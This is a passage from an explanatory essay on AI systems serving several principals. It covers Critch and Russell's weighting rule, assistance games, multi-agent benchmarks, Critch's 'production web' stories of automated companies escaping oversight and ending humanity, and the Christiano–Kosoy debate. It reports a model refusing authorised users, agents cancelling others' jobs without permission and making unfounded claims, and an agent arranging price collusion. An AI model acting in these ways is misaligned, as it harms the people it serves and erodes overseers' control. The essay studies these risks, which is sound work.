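Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights the principals agreed on at the start. $P_1(o)$ is the probability, under the first principal's original beliefs, of what the machine has since observed, given its earlier actions. $E_1[U_1 \mid o,a]$ is the first principal's expected utility from the action, under that principal's beliefs updated on the observations. The second principal's terms are defined in the same way. Critch and Russell proved that a plan is Pareto optimal, judged by each principal's own beliefs and utilities, exactly when it follows this rule for some starting weights.

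Suppose two principals start with equal weights of 0.5. One gives rain a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.1, and it rains. Multiplying each principal's weight by the probability they gave to rain produces 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. To make the weights add up to 1, we divide both by their total, 0.50, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. If both principals make the same forecasts for the next day and it rains again, the weights become about 0.99 and 0.01. If the second day is dry, they return to 0.5 each.

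The same arithmetic explains how the robot divides the cake. If the cake is red, Alice's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which is above two thirds, so she gets all of it. If each of them had been only 60 percent sure, her weight would have risen only to 0.6, below the threshold, and the robot would have halved the cake. Both would have preferred this, since the bet would have been worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them, less than half the cake is worth.

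A statistician uses the same calculation, Bayes' rule, to work out which of two forecasters is more likely to be right. But here the better forecaster gains influence over the machine's predictions, and the machine also gives more weight to what that person wants. If the two principals share the same beliefs, their weights always change by the same factor, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

The loser may come to regret the deal. If the cake is red, Bob gets nothing, although halving it would have given him 20. He may still think the bet was reasonable when he made it, but he now has good reason to want it cancelled. Critch and Russell therefore add the condition that the principals must remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. That condition is hard to meet if each stakeholder can switch the system off alone, because Bob could use the switch, or threaten to, as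 soon as he saw a red cake. If switching it off required both of them, Bob could not escape the bet on his own, but he would also need Alice's consent to stop a robot that had malfunctioned.

A more basic objection is that the agreement may not deserve much respect. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes what economists call spurious unanimity. Two groups of voters disagree about a proposal, and each believes that more than two thirds of the electorate is on its side. Both groups welcome a rule requiring a two-thirds majority, but only because at least one of them is wrong. The cake bet has the same weakness. Halving the cake produces a total utility of 40, while the bet produces 30 whatever the colour. And if Alice and Bob assigned the same probability to a red cake, whatever it was, at least one of them would rather halve it.

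Critch and Russell's machine does avoid another difficulty, because it judges Alice's prospects by her beliefs and Bob's by his. According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), earlier economists had shown that respecting unanimity leads to dictatorship when people's beliefs differ. Those results concern a planner who must hold one set of beliefs and one utility function, as an individual would.

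The result also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob learned that Alice had spoken to the baker, he should change his mind about the colour instead of betting. So the rule best suits disagreements that survive discussion, and spurious agreement is most worrying when the principals haven't discussed their beliefs.

### Getting people to show what they want

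The cake robot knows Alice's and Bob's utilities, but a real system would have to learn them. In an assistance game, a standard model of this problem, a robot tries to maximise a person's payoff, which it doesn't initially know. The person wants the robot to learn this payoff, so they have an incentive to teach it honestly.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise some combination of their payoffs, such as the sum. Each person still cares about their own payoff, so they may now gain by misleading the robot. Suppose the robot sets the temperature of a shared office to the average of what two people request. Ann wants 20 degrees and Bo wants 24, so honest requests would produce 22. If Ann asks for 16 instead, she gets the 20 she wanted. Bo can respond by asking for 28, which brings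 the room back to 22 but leaves the robot with false information about what both people want.

A theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 limits how far a designer can remove the incentive to exaggerate. Fickinger and colleagues applied it to robots that learn by watching people act, in cases where people care little about what happens during the demonstration compared with what the robot does afterwards. A deterministic method can then give each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if one person decides or the robot has just two outcomes to choose from. The theorem assumes that people might have any preferences at all, and the limit can sometimes be avoided when preferences are more restricted. With three people in the office, for example, choosing the middle request would give nobody a reason to exaggerate, as long as everyone prefers temperatures closer to their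 ideal.

Lying becomes less attractive when demonstrating a false preference is unpleasant. If Ann had to sit in a 16-degree office for a week to convince the robot that she liked it, she might prefer to be honest. Later in 2020, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues used a similar arrangement in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*. People first do work that benefits them and reveals their preferences, and then the robot acts for the group. The paper describes a mechanism of this kind that makes honesty the best strategy without making anyone a dictator or limiting the possible outcomes to two. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the work that reveals people's preferences also has consequences of its own.

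Today's language models have a more basic problem, because developers have mostly trained them to expect one user at a time. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on requests from several simulated colleagues. In one test, a model had to use the company's overall goals and each person's rank to decide whose instructions to follow, and then carry them out. When requests conflicted, accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 92.4 to 82.0 percent for Qwen3.5-397B.

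In another test, the models had to protect confidential information while answering people entitled to see it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness to authorised users, so it protected information partly by refusing people it should have helped. The best model at arranging meetings found a valid time in only 80 percent of cases.

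Yang and colleagues fixed the rules of authority and access in advance, so their tests measure whether a model can follow a settlement people have already reached, not whether it can find a fair one. The errors are large enough to matter to an office. Better training could plausibly reduce them, but a developer would still have to decide how much weight Alice and Bob should have.

### Many principals and many systems

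Critch and Krueger's four research directions for multi/multi delegation concern relationships between people who do not all control the same system. One direction, capacity oversight criteria, would specify how much computing power, data or other resources a developer can have before outsiders should be able to inspect that developer. The aim is to identify groups that could build prepotent AI, which no group of humans could stop. Some farming rules in the United States similarly apply only above a certain level of production or fuel storage. Publishing a threshold may encourage developers to stay just below it.

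Social contract learning would teach AI systems to respect people they don't work for. Critch and Krueger imagine Alice and Bob, employees of different companies, on a date. Alice offers to have her company buy Bob's products at an absurdly high price. Bob's shareholders would profit, but he refuses because Alice would be betraying her employer. A sales agent that acted only on what Bob's company wanted might accept, unless the company wanted it to respect norms against such betrayals.

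Reimplementation security would stop one stakeholder from altering a system in a way that endangers everyone else. If two hospital departments have agreed that their assistants will share intensive care beds, neither department should be able to quietly change its own assistant to hoard them. Possible methods include disguising a program's code and restricting access to the hardware needed to reverse-engineer it. But a badly behaved AI system could use the same methods to prevent people from repairing it.

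### Human-compatible equilibria

The fourth direction concerns whether people can keep a stable place among AI systems that might replace them. In game theory, an equilibrium is usually a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Critch and Krueger start from a variant, program equilibrium, in which two players each submit a computer program and the programs interact. The players are in equilibrium if neither would want to replace their own program after seeing the other's.

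One proposal includes a person by using a triple, (*H*, *P*, *Q*), where *H* is the human, *Q* is an AI system, and *P* is a program that models how the human makes decisions. The triple is a human-compatible equilibrium if *P* and *Q* are in program equilibrium and *P*'s interactions with *Q* predict the human's interactions with *Q* very accurately. The assurance this gives depends on how good the model of the human is and whether *Q* will rely on it.

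Critch and Krueger illustrate what happens without an equilibrium with a business owner who writes a blog to attract customers. Her competitors hire firms that design pages to rank highly in search results. She lets such a firm choose the layout, then the headlines, and eventually write everything. Suppose, for illustration, that the blog earns her $1,000 a month if she writes it and $1,500 if the firm does. If the firm charges $600, she is better off writing it herself. If its price falls to $200, she gains $300 a month by having the firm write it. Her role was stable only at the old price, so a useful theory would also need to account for how robust an equilibrium is to cheaper and better machines.

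People may be slower than machines or make worse decisions. Their minds are also harder to inspect, which could exclude them even when they are trustworthy. In 2019, Critch showed that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate by proving things about each other's behavior. This works even in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does. A person cannot hand over their source code, but Critch and Krueger hoped that good models of human thinking would let AI systems judge when a person will cooperate, so that an economy built on such proofs would not leave people out.

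They also give a trivial example of a secure human role: a game in which the other side asks "Are you human?" and gives a reward only if the answer is yes. A website could do the same by promoting posts written by people. But the arrangement is stable only if neither side wants to replace its part. If readers like machine-written posts just as much and those posts bring in more advertising, the website's owners have a reason to drop the check.

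A better theory of stable relationships could backfire by helping AI systems cooperate with one another in ways that exclude people. Critch and Krueger offered the definition as a starting point for research. It does not show whether human-compatible equilibria exist for most jobs.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

Researchers can now test small versions of multi/multi delegation. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated groups of users who had to share a limited resource. In some runs, each user had a separate agent and the agents could communicate directly. In others, each user had an agent but the agents could not communicate directly. In a third arrangement, one agent coordinated for everyone, so the experiment directly compares multi/multi with multi/single delegation. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models in each.

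The table shows average results for Claude Opus 5 in three settings. In the first, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers wanted their changes added to a shared codebase before a deadline. In the third, a fully booked clinic could make room for an urgent patient only by moving someone else's appointment.

| Setting | What the score measures | One coordinator | One agent per user, able to communicate |
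|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Shared codebase | Value of accepted changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

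The separate agents failed in different ways. In the computing setting, many did nothing. As groups grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a good group score could hide behaviour that users would resent. In the personal assistant setting, agents often placed the group's order before receiving a message that contained the request. In more than half of the runs with Claude teams, an agent also made a claim about a person without evidence.

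Direct messages did not always help. In the clinic, where agents could also leave notes in patients' records, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81 percent of the time without direct messages and about 70 percent with them. The coordinator was not always best either. Instructions telling the clinic's agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised Opus 5's success to 95 percent, compared with the coordinator's 84. In the computing setting, a lead agent told to rank jobs by value helped the Claude teams beat the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8. In the personal assistant setting, letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference, but blocking the order until the agent had read its messages helped a lot.

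These simulations can isolate the effect of dividing the work. The researchers chose requests that the models could handle individually, then changed who served whom, so differences in the results mostly reflect coordination. The simulations are good evidence that agents which serve one user well can serve a group badly, and they can reveal causes that a designer might fix.

The simulations are much weaker evidence about the real economy. Their users could not pay each other to wait, sue an agent that cancelled their jobs, or stop dealing with it next time. The coordinator received everyone's requests and had authority to act on them all, whereas no real institution has that much information about every company or that much power over them. A real economy also has much more to lose from a single failure, and no researcher can rerun events with a better rule. We can't tell from the simulations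 whether these differences would make coordination easier or harder overall.

They also don't test what competent, intent-aligned systems would do. Better models might learn not to stall, invent facts or order dinner before reading their messages. Christiano and the other critics could therefore accept every result without changing their view.

Conflicting incentives could remain after those mistakes disappear. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents deal with other organisations, describes agents that share a daily allowance of calls to an online service. Suppose ten agents share 1,100 calls, and each needs 100 to finish its task carefully or 150 to finish it quickly. One or two can hurry without harming the others. If all ten hurry at the same pace, the allowance runs out after each has made 110 calls, and nobody finishes. Agents that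 foresaw this could agree to use 100 calls each, but any one would still gain by secretly using 150. The framework therefore recommends that a shared authority enforce the limit, since an agent that respects it while others don't loses out.

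## The production web stories and the idea of a robust agent-agnostic process

In Critch's production web, automated companies compete to produce more, and together they use up the land, water and air that people need to live.

The idea comes from the 2020 report, in which Critch and Krueger sorted risks into two tiers. The first covers the deployment of misaligned prepotent AI, for example by developers who do not recognise how powerful their system is. The second covers hazardous social conditions, and one of its four entries, risk type 2b, is the economic displacement of humans. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes type 2b as a "slippery slope" from unemployment to extinction, both caused by automation. It isn't obvious why unemployment should lead to extinction, since people without jobs can still vote, own shares and collect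 pensions. Critch tries to describe the steps between them in the production web stories.

### From management software to extinction

The first version starts when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to make "management assistants", which analyze a company's cash flow, working routines, messages and office relationships, and then recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle some quarrels.

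Competition then spreads the software through nearly every industry. Companies that keep making decisions the old way fall behind, so the rest are under strong pressure to automate, and some even replace their chief executives with software.

The most automated companies also begin to trade with each other, since they respond faster and can handle more deals at once. They work in materials, property, construction and utilities, and they include a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. This network, the production web, comes to need nothing from outside companies. For example, a steelmaker could sell beams to a builder, which puts up a factory for a robot maker, which sells robots to the steelmaker. All three could stay busy without selling anything to people. One company in the web develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software.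 Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

Meanwhile, people lose track of what the companies are doing. Each company roughly tries to maximise production in its industry, but its real objective is encoded in a huge set of trained parameters that nobody can interpret. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow for them, which leaves auditors without the payment records they normally follow. Board members are worried, but they can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or "merely appeasing" it.

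By this time the companies are supplying people with cheap goods of every kind, which makes it hard to take them to court because the antitrust law in the story mainly covers harm to consumers. When people finally agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended, and stopping them would cut off supplies that everyone depends on. The companies no longer have to keep people happy, so less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need but the machines don't, gradually run out or become unusable.

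The finished web meets the 2020 report's definition of a misaligned prepotent AI technology because people can neither stop it nor survive it, though no single company in the web has to meet that definition.

The early steps mostly exaggerate things that already happen. Companies copy their rivals' software, and regulators struggle to follow complicated transactions. The critics concentrated on the last step, which is the least explained. Board members need food, air and water too, but the story does not describe what happens when one of them asks the company to protect the water supply.

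### Four versions of the story

Critch told the story four times, changing who does what.

| Version | Where automation starts | How people lose oversight | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, management first | Managers, then engineers | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies | Years |
| 1b, engineering first | Engineers, then managers | As in 1a | Years |
| 1c, banks adapt | Managers, as in 1a | Banks automate, and countries compete to have the loosest rules | Years |
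| 1d, autonomous online organisations | Deal-making | Few people notice, and the organisations influence the news | Little more than a year |

In all four stories, automated organisations trade with one another and supply people with plenty of cheap or free goods. All four end the same way, with people realising too late that the organisations' objectives are incompatible with human survival.

Version 1c gives human institutions the most to do. Some banks automate to keep up with the companies' transactions. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how that spending will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then either follow or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find no way to do it short of civil war against the companies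 and everyone who depends on them.

Version 1d begins with a fictional company, CoinMart, that wants people to use its new digital currency. It releases free software for automated bargaining, which developers use to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that hold money and make contracts without human managers. Five DAOs exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. One buys property companies and builds free houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. Many homeowners receive free cars and yachts to discourage them from asking for regulation.

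In the second year, three DAOs start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five others a day. If none shut down, the total would multiply by six every day, so one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. After eleven days there would be more than two per square kilometre of land. In the story the spread takes months and factories close when their resources run out, so materials must limit growth more than assembly speed does.

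Besides changing the actors and the timetable, version 1d adds leaks and threats. Its DAOs run anonymous news sites that leak information to weaken companies' bargaining positions, and armed drones visit some national leaders to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. In the slower versions, the web can grow without threats. A reader who thinks the main danger is scheming AI systems could accept version 1d as a story about several such systems instead of one.

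### What makes a process robust and agent-agnostic

Critch used the variations to introduce what he called a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one member gets distracted, the group keeps going and that person hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who does which job. Whoever is in front chooses the way and the others follow, and people may change places several times before they arrive.

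Critch suspected that aligning or shutting down a particular system or company would not stop some dangerous processes involving AI, and might even be harder than changing the rules for everybody. Similarly, persuading a whole group of friends not to go to a restaurant may be easier than keeping one of them away, because a friend who stays behind misses dinner with the others, while nobody has to miss it if the group goes somewhere else. Critch described the problem as one of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules under which people pursuing their own aims produce a good result.

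Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch thanked for input on the concept, explained it further in the comments as tkgilbert. Gilbert's version is about roles, such as producer and consumer, and the structure of the market that contains them. To explain a multipolar failure, Gilbert would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, how regulation works, and whether companies are likely to gain control of their regulators. The answers would often explain more than any particular company's decisions.

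In a second comment, tkgilbert suggested that particular kinds of market failure are the most likely path to multipolar failure, and that they might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies. Such grounds would address the point in the story where cheap goods protect the companies from the courts. But competition drives the process in the production web, so the new law would have to differ from ordinary antitrust law, which tries to make companies compete harder and can forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down together.

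Critch argued that a robust process probably has a control loop, meaning feedback that keeps it going after a disturbance. For example, if an open window cools a room, a thermostat detects the change and runs the heating until the room is warm again. Among the walkers, a person who falls behind can see the gap and walks faster. In the production web, the feedback is competitive pressure. A company that automates less has higher costs, loses customers and investment, and must either automate or shrink.

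This feedback works whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether companies bypass the banks or the banks automate themselves. Critch hoped that people could therefore predict some features of the future, such as the replacement of humans by machines, and perhaps change them, without knowing exactly how they would come about. He asked readers not to treat the process as an agent with wishes of its own.

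The comparison with a thermostat is imperfect because a thermostat corrects the temperature in both directions and has a setting that someone can change, while competitive pressure in the stories pushes only towards more automation, and no one sets the level. The production web is more like a ratchet, since nothing in the stories would bring a human manager back once a cheaper machine has the job. Critch wondered whether "resilient" might be a better word than "robust", but it suits the walkers, who return to their course, better than it suits the production web.

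Such processes can also be good. Critch mentioned high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents. An air traffic control centre stays safe across shift changes because its procedures and cross-checks do not depend on which controllers are on duty. Critch also supported a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield to have organisations compete to provide AI regulation, which would help rules keep up with technology.

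Critch credited several precursors, including work on AI companies racing to lower their safety standards, Scott Alexander's "ascended economy" of companies that operate without humans, Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's idea of "structural risk", and Charles Perrow's work on accidents in tightly coupled systems. He wanted to add the observation that different agents could carry out the same steps.

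### Two explanations and two remedies

Critch wrote that if one of the first three stories came true, there would be two ways to explain it. The agent-focused explanation is that a great many agents destroyed humanity together, with each playing a significant part and none mainly responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce more led to processes that gradually excluded people, first from control of the world and then from existence.

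He did not think these explanations conflicted, any more than chemistry and biology conflict as descriptions of the human body. But they lead to different remedies. The agent-focused remedy is to make sure every agent has a strong enough preference against pushing humans aside or killing them. The agent-agnostic remedy is to lower competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of doing business.

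Suppose ten automated food companies can buy a cheap fertiliser whose manufacture poisons a river. If nine have systems that refuse to buy it, the tenth has the lowest costs and takes business from the others. A tax on the fertiliser could remove that advantage, which would make it cheaper for companies to install systems that take harm to the river into account. Those systems would in turn be less likely to look for ways around the tax.

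The example supports Critch's claim that the remedies are complementary. His stronger claim, that both are "arguably necessary", is harder to defend. The river would be safe without a tax if every system in all ten companies refused, and it would be safe even with indifferent systems if the tax were high enough and nobody could evade it. Both remedies are necessary only if neither is likely to work completely. That is reasonable to expect of laws and AI training, but the stories don't provide evidence for it.

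The agent-agnostic remedy is also much less specific. Critch acknowledged that researchers still had to work out how much pressure would be tolerable in a given industry, and what the people involved would need to see before accepting a new arrangement as more cooperative. He thought the problems could be solved but did not try to show this in the post, arguing that people should be able to recognise a danger before anyone knows how to prevent it.

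### Does changing the agents test the idea?

The four versions reach the same ending with different agents, but this is weak evidence that the ending is hard to avoid, because Critch wrote all four and the pressure to automate wins in each. If slower companies always fall behind in a story, changing which jobs disappear first won't alter the result.

Suppose ten delivery companies have human managers, spend $90 on each delivery and charge $100. Nine automate, which cuts their costs to $80, and they lower their price to $85. If the tenth company matches that price, it loses $5 on every delivery. The process is agent-agnostic because all ten companies started with the same costs, so the same thing would happen to any one of them that held out.

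Critch's variations mostly leave conditions such as savings and regulation unchanged, but changing them is more informative. If automation saved only $1 per delivery, and customers would pay $2 more to be able to telephone a human manager, the tenth company could stay as it was. If a law required every company to keep its managers, all of the companies would still spend $90 and none could undercut the rest. These changes show how large the savings must be, and how weak the rules must be, before the process takes over.

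Version 1c is a partial exception. In this version, governments respond but fail because companies can move to countries with looser rules, and a critic can examine that reason separately. Still, Critch wrote that for the web to become fully autonomous, it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, "only that they fall behind eventually". He did not write a version in which they keep up, and it would have been useful to know what that would take.

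A process can be robust against one kind of interference and not another, as the spread of self-service petrol pumps shows. These pumps save the cost of an attendant, and in most of the United States they replaced attendants decades ago. A station owner who wanted to keep attendants would have had to charge more than the station across the road. But New Jersey has banned self-service since 1949, and its stations still have attendants. The state law withstood a pressure to automate that individual owners could not resist. That fits Critch's advice to change the rules for everybody, but it is also a reason to doubt that competition must eventually defeat every rule. However, the law was easier to maintain than it would be in version 1c, because petrol stations can't move to another state and go on serving the same drivers, whereas the companies in that story can easily move abroad.

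Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 until 2023, when it let drivers throughout the state fill their own tanks. The claim that automation always wins eventually can't be proved wrong if "eventually" can mean any length of time, because even a 72-year delay is consistent with it. To be testable, a claim that a process is robust should specify which disturbances the process can survive and how soon it will recover from them. The claim would then be wrong if one company's refusal permanently changed the outcome, if a modest rule held for longer than predicted, or if less automated companies kept their market share.

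The stories do establish the more limited point that people could disagree completely about which jobs AI will take first and still face the same danger, as long as the pressure is strong enough.

### How efficient companies really are

LessWrong holds an annual review in which users reconsider older posts. *Prizes for the 2021 Review* (2023) lists Critch's post and Christiano's failure story among the winners of a $400 bronze prize.

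Reviewers disagreed about the post's value. In a review in *All of adamShimi's Comments + Replies*, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi called it one of the most important posts ever written on how AI might cause a catastrophe. Shimi valued it for showing that a disaster does not require one agent to take over the world, and had asked everyone they mentored in alignment to study it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, replied that the biggest problems do involve agency and that the post was a distraction from them. He agreed that it was well written and that it illustrated some important problems that do not involve agency. The two differed on how much of the total danger comes from those problems, and four invented stories could hardly settle that question.

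Shimi also raised the objection about efficiency. When another commenter, Raymond Arnold, asked what was imperfect about the post, Shimi answered that nearly all of the stories assume a large part of the economy can always make the most efficient change and always does. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time if they are big enough, and customers may rebel against changes they dislike. Shimi expected that more detailed stories could account for most of these factors.

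In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), Chad Syverson reported that within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. The gap would be much smaller if competition quickly eliminated plants that failed to copy the best methods. More productive plants are more likely to survive and grow, so the feedback in Critch's stories exists, but it is slow.

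A slow process may still lead to the same outcome. Suppose automated companies make up 1 percent of an economy and grow by 20 percent a year while the rest grows by 2 percent. They would make up half of the economy after about 28 years, even if no other company copied them. If they grew by only 5 percent a year, it would take almost 160 years. Neither result requires the older companies to be efficient. The production web requires only one group of companies that grows faster than the rest of the economy and can operate without it.

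Inefficiency matters more for how much time people have to respond. A government that could not respond to the DAOs of version 1d within six months might well respond to a change that took 28 years. Customers' resistance, however, could reduce the growth rate itself. That resistance would weaken as the companies in the web began selling mainly to each other, but they would first have to grow to that point while still relying on people as customers.

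### Businesses run by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

The opening steps of the stories have now been partly tried in practice. In early 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The model chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

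Newer models did better in the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper better tools and stricter procedures, and added a second agent as chief executive. Using an AI manager is close to the starting point of version 1a, but this one did not manage very well. When the shopkeeper asked to treat a customer leniently, the chief executive agreed about eight times as often as it refused.

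Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. In a version with competing machines, Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals to agree on prices. This is some evidence against the idea that competition must keep pushing automated companies forward, because the agents agreed to compete less. But the agreement came at their customers' expense, so it would not reassure Critch.

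These trials covered tiny businesses, and models improved considerably during the rest of 2026. Still, the trials show that losing money in one year was poor evidence that AI systems would lose money in the next. They didn't resemble a production web, because people owned the shops, bought the goods and could end the trial whenever they liked.

In ordinary companies, automation has advanced furthest in programming, so version 1b has so far been a better guide than 1a. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025. They used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but most said they could fully delegate no more than 20 percent of it, even though they had excellent access to the technology and strong reasons to use it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), the company studied actions that its customers' agents took through its developer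 service, such as editing a file or sending a message. It estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73 percent of them and that only 0.8 percent were irreversible.

The same study found that people supervised Anthropic's programming agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They had stopped checking every action and were intervening when something looked wrong. If Critch is right about competitive pressure, interruptions should eventually become rarer too, even where they still catch mistakes, because a company that waits for them will be slower than one that doesn't.

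## Whether the automated companies are failing their own owners

The production web stories end with the automated companies' owners dying along with everyone else. Vanessa Kosoy commented on Critch's post that the management assistants and online organisations were not aligned with the goals of their own users and owners. If she was right, the stories are about AI systems failing the people they work for, a familiar problem that can arise with one person and one system. Christiano made the same objection at greater length.

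### The objection as an argument

Neither of them set it out formally, but the argument needs only three premises:

1. The owners of each company want to stay alive and to receive what the company earns.
2. If an AI system was trying to do what its owners want, and could foresee the danger, it would protect their lives and pay them the proceeds, or at least warn them that it could not.
3. In the stories, very capable systems do neither.

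It follows that the systems are not trying to do what their owners want, so they are misaligned in the ordinary sense.

The condition about foreseeing the danger matters because an intent-aligned system can still make mistakes, like the loyal assistant who buys the wrong fruit. But the companies in the stories outmanoeuvre courts, regulators and governments, so they seem very unlikely to overlook an oxygen shortage.

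Critch asked Kosoy whether she had inferred her conclusion from the bad ending or had found particular decisions that were misaligned. He invited her to pick a decision by a single system, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system could have made it. This was a reasonable challenge, because a bad ending alone is weak evidence of misalignment. When every household's assistant drove to the market at closing time, nobody got any fruit, although all the assistants were loyal. Christiano agreed that the stories describe few concrete decisions, which makes it hard to say whether any of them is misaligned, but he still thought the stories strongly suggested misalignment.

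Kosoy accepted that a world with many AI systems could create extra problems. Systems aligned with different users might harm each other's users in a tragedy of the commons, like herders who each add one more animal to a shared pasture until the grass is gone. Aligned systems might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, and so would need to be at least as capable. Critch replied that he had the tragedy of the commons in mind, though Kosoy's complaint was that the stories did not show one.

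### Christiano's questions

Christiano went through the first story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* almost line by line. He asked why its companies would try to maximise production if they were aligned with their shareholders. Competition can explain why companies produce and save a great deal, but it doesn't determine what anyone does with the proceeds. People who trade also produce a lot, and most of it eventually becomes something they want. He asked why the result would differ when aligned machines do the trading.

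Christiano also pointed out that an aligned company would look much like the others for most of the story. It would be fully automated, trade with the rest of the production web and produce about as efficiently as its rivals. Suppose two automated steelmakers run identical mills and each earns $100 million a year. One asks its owners what to do with the money, and the other builds more mills without asking. An inspector who visited the mills could not tell them apart. Christiano wanted to know when the aligned company would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests, and how it could lose the ability to pay them.

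Christiano read the story's description of the companies' opaque objectives as a direct statement that the companies are misaligned. Critch said he would have called them "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to use Christiano's word.

Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't discuss the situation openly with the worried directors. Even if all the companies were caught in a trap that none of them wanted, the executive would have a good reason to explain it, because people might help the companies get out. Christiano allowed that the machines, like the humans, might not see the trap, but he found it hard to say why they wouldn't without knowing how it worked.

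He then asked what an individual chief executive decides as its company stops benefiting people, and suggested two possibilities. Aligned chief executives might have handed over to unaligned ones, in which case Kosoy's objection applies to the successors. Or they might still want to help people but fear losing to competitors if they do. About the second possibility, he asked what they would have to give up, and why they could not gather resources in much the same way while letting shareholders decide how to use them.

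His last question was about the ending, where somebody is still supplying the machines with electricity and building their factories. If the machines were aligned, they should put the same effort into supplying food and oxygen when people were running out.

### Critch's reply: fewer and fewer check-ins

Critch supplied much of the detail missing from the post when he answered the question about the chief executive. In his scenario, the board at first corrects the automated chief executive at meetings he called alignment check-ins, which make the company follow the board's wishes more closely. Eventually the board realises that these slow meetings are making the company uncompetitive, so it tells the chief executive to act without them more and more often.

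The chief executive might warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less well. In Critch's account, they reply with something like "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the other boards would stop, but neither the boards nor their chief executives reach an agreement with the rest of the world. The open conversation that Christiano expected does not happen, because the board has already given up the meetings where it would have taken place.

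Critch considered this chief executive "highly aligned" with its board because it follows the order to go much faster, even though this means making more trade-offs that the directors wish were unnecessary. The same thing happens at other companies, and the machines as a group gradually become less aligned with human values. Critch thought companies would find it easy to cooperate on a simple objective such as production, but hard on a complicated one such as protecting what people care about. Each board accepts the decline in its own company but wishes all the others would prevent it in theirs.

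Critch called this a bargaining failure, an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement they could have made. He had thought this reading of the stories was obvious, and he apologised for not using the term in them.

The middle of this account is believable. People often give up supervision to save time, as many experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent did. But those users still stepped in when something looked wrong, and for Critch's account to hold, the boards would have to stop doing that too.

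The account is less convincing about the end of the story. The board orders the chief executive to act faster and accepts that some decisions will be worse, but it does not order anyone to use up the oxygen. Critch also measures alignment against two different standards. He calls the chief executive highly aligned with its board, but says the machines are losing their alignment with human values. A chief executive can meet the first standard and fail the second when its board wants something that harms other people. This is harder when the harm would kill the directors themselves.

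### Christiano's answer: keeping the board locally happy

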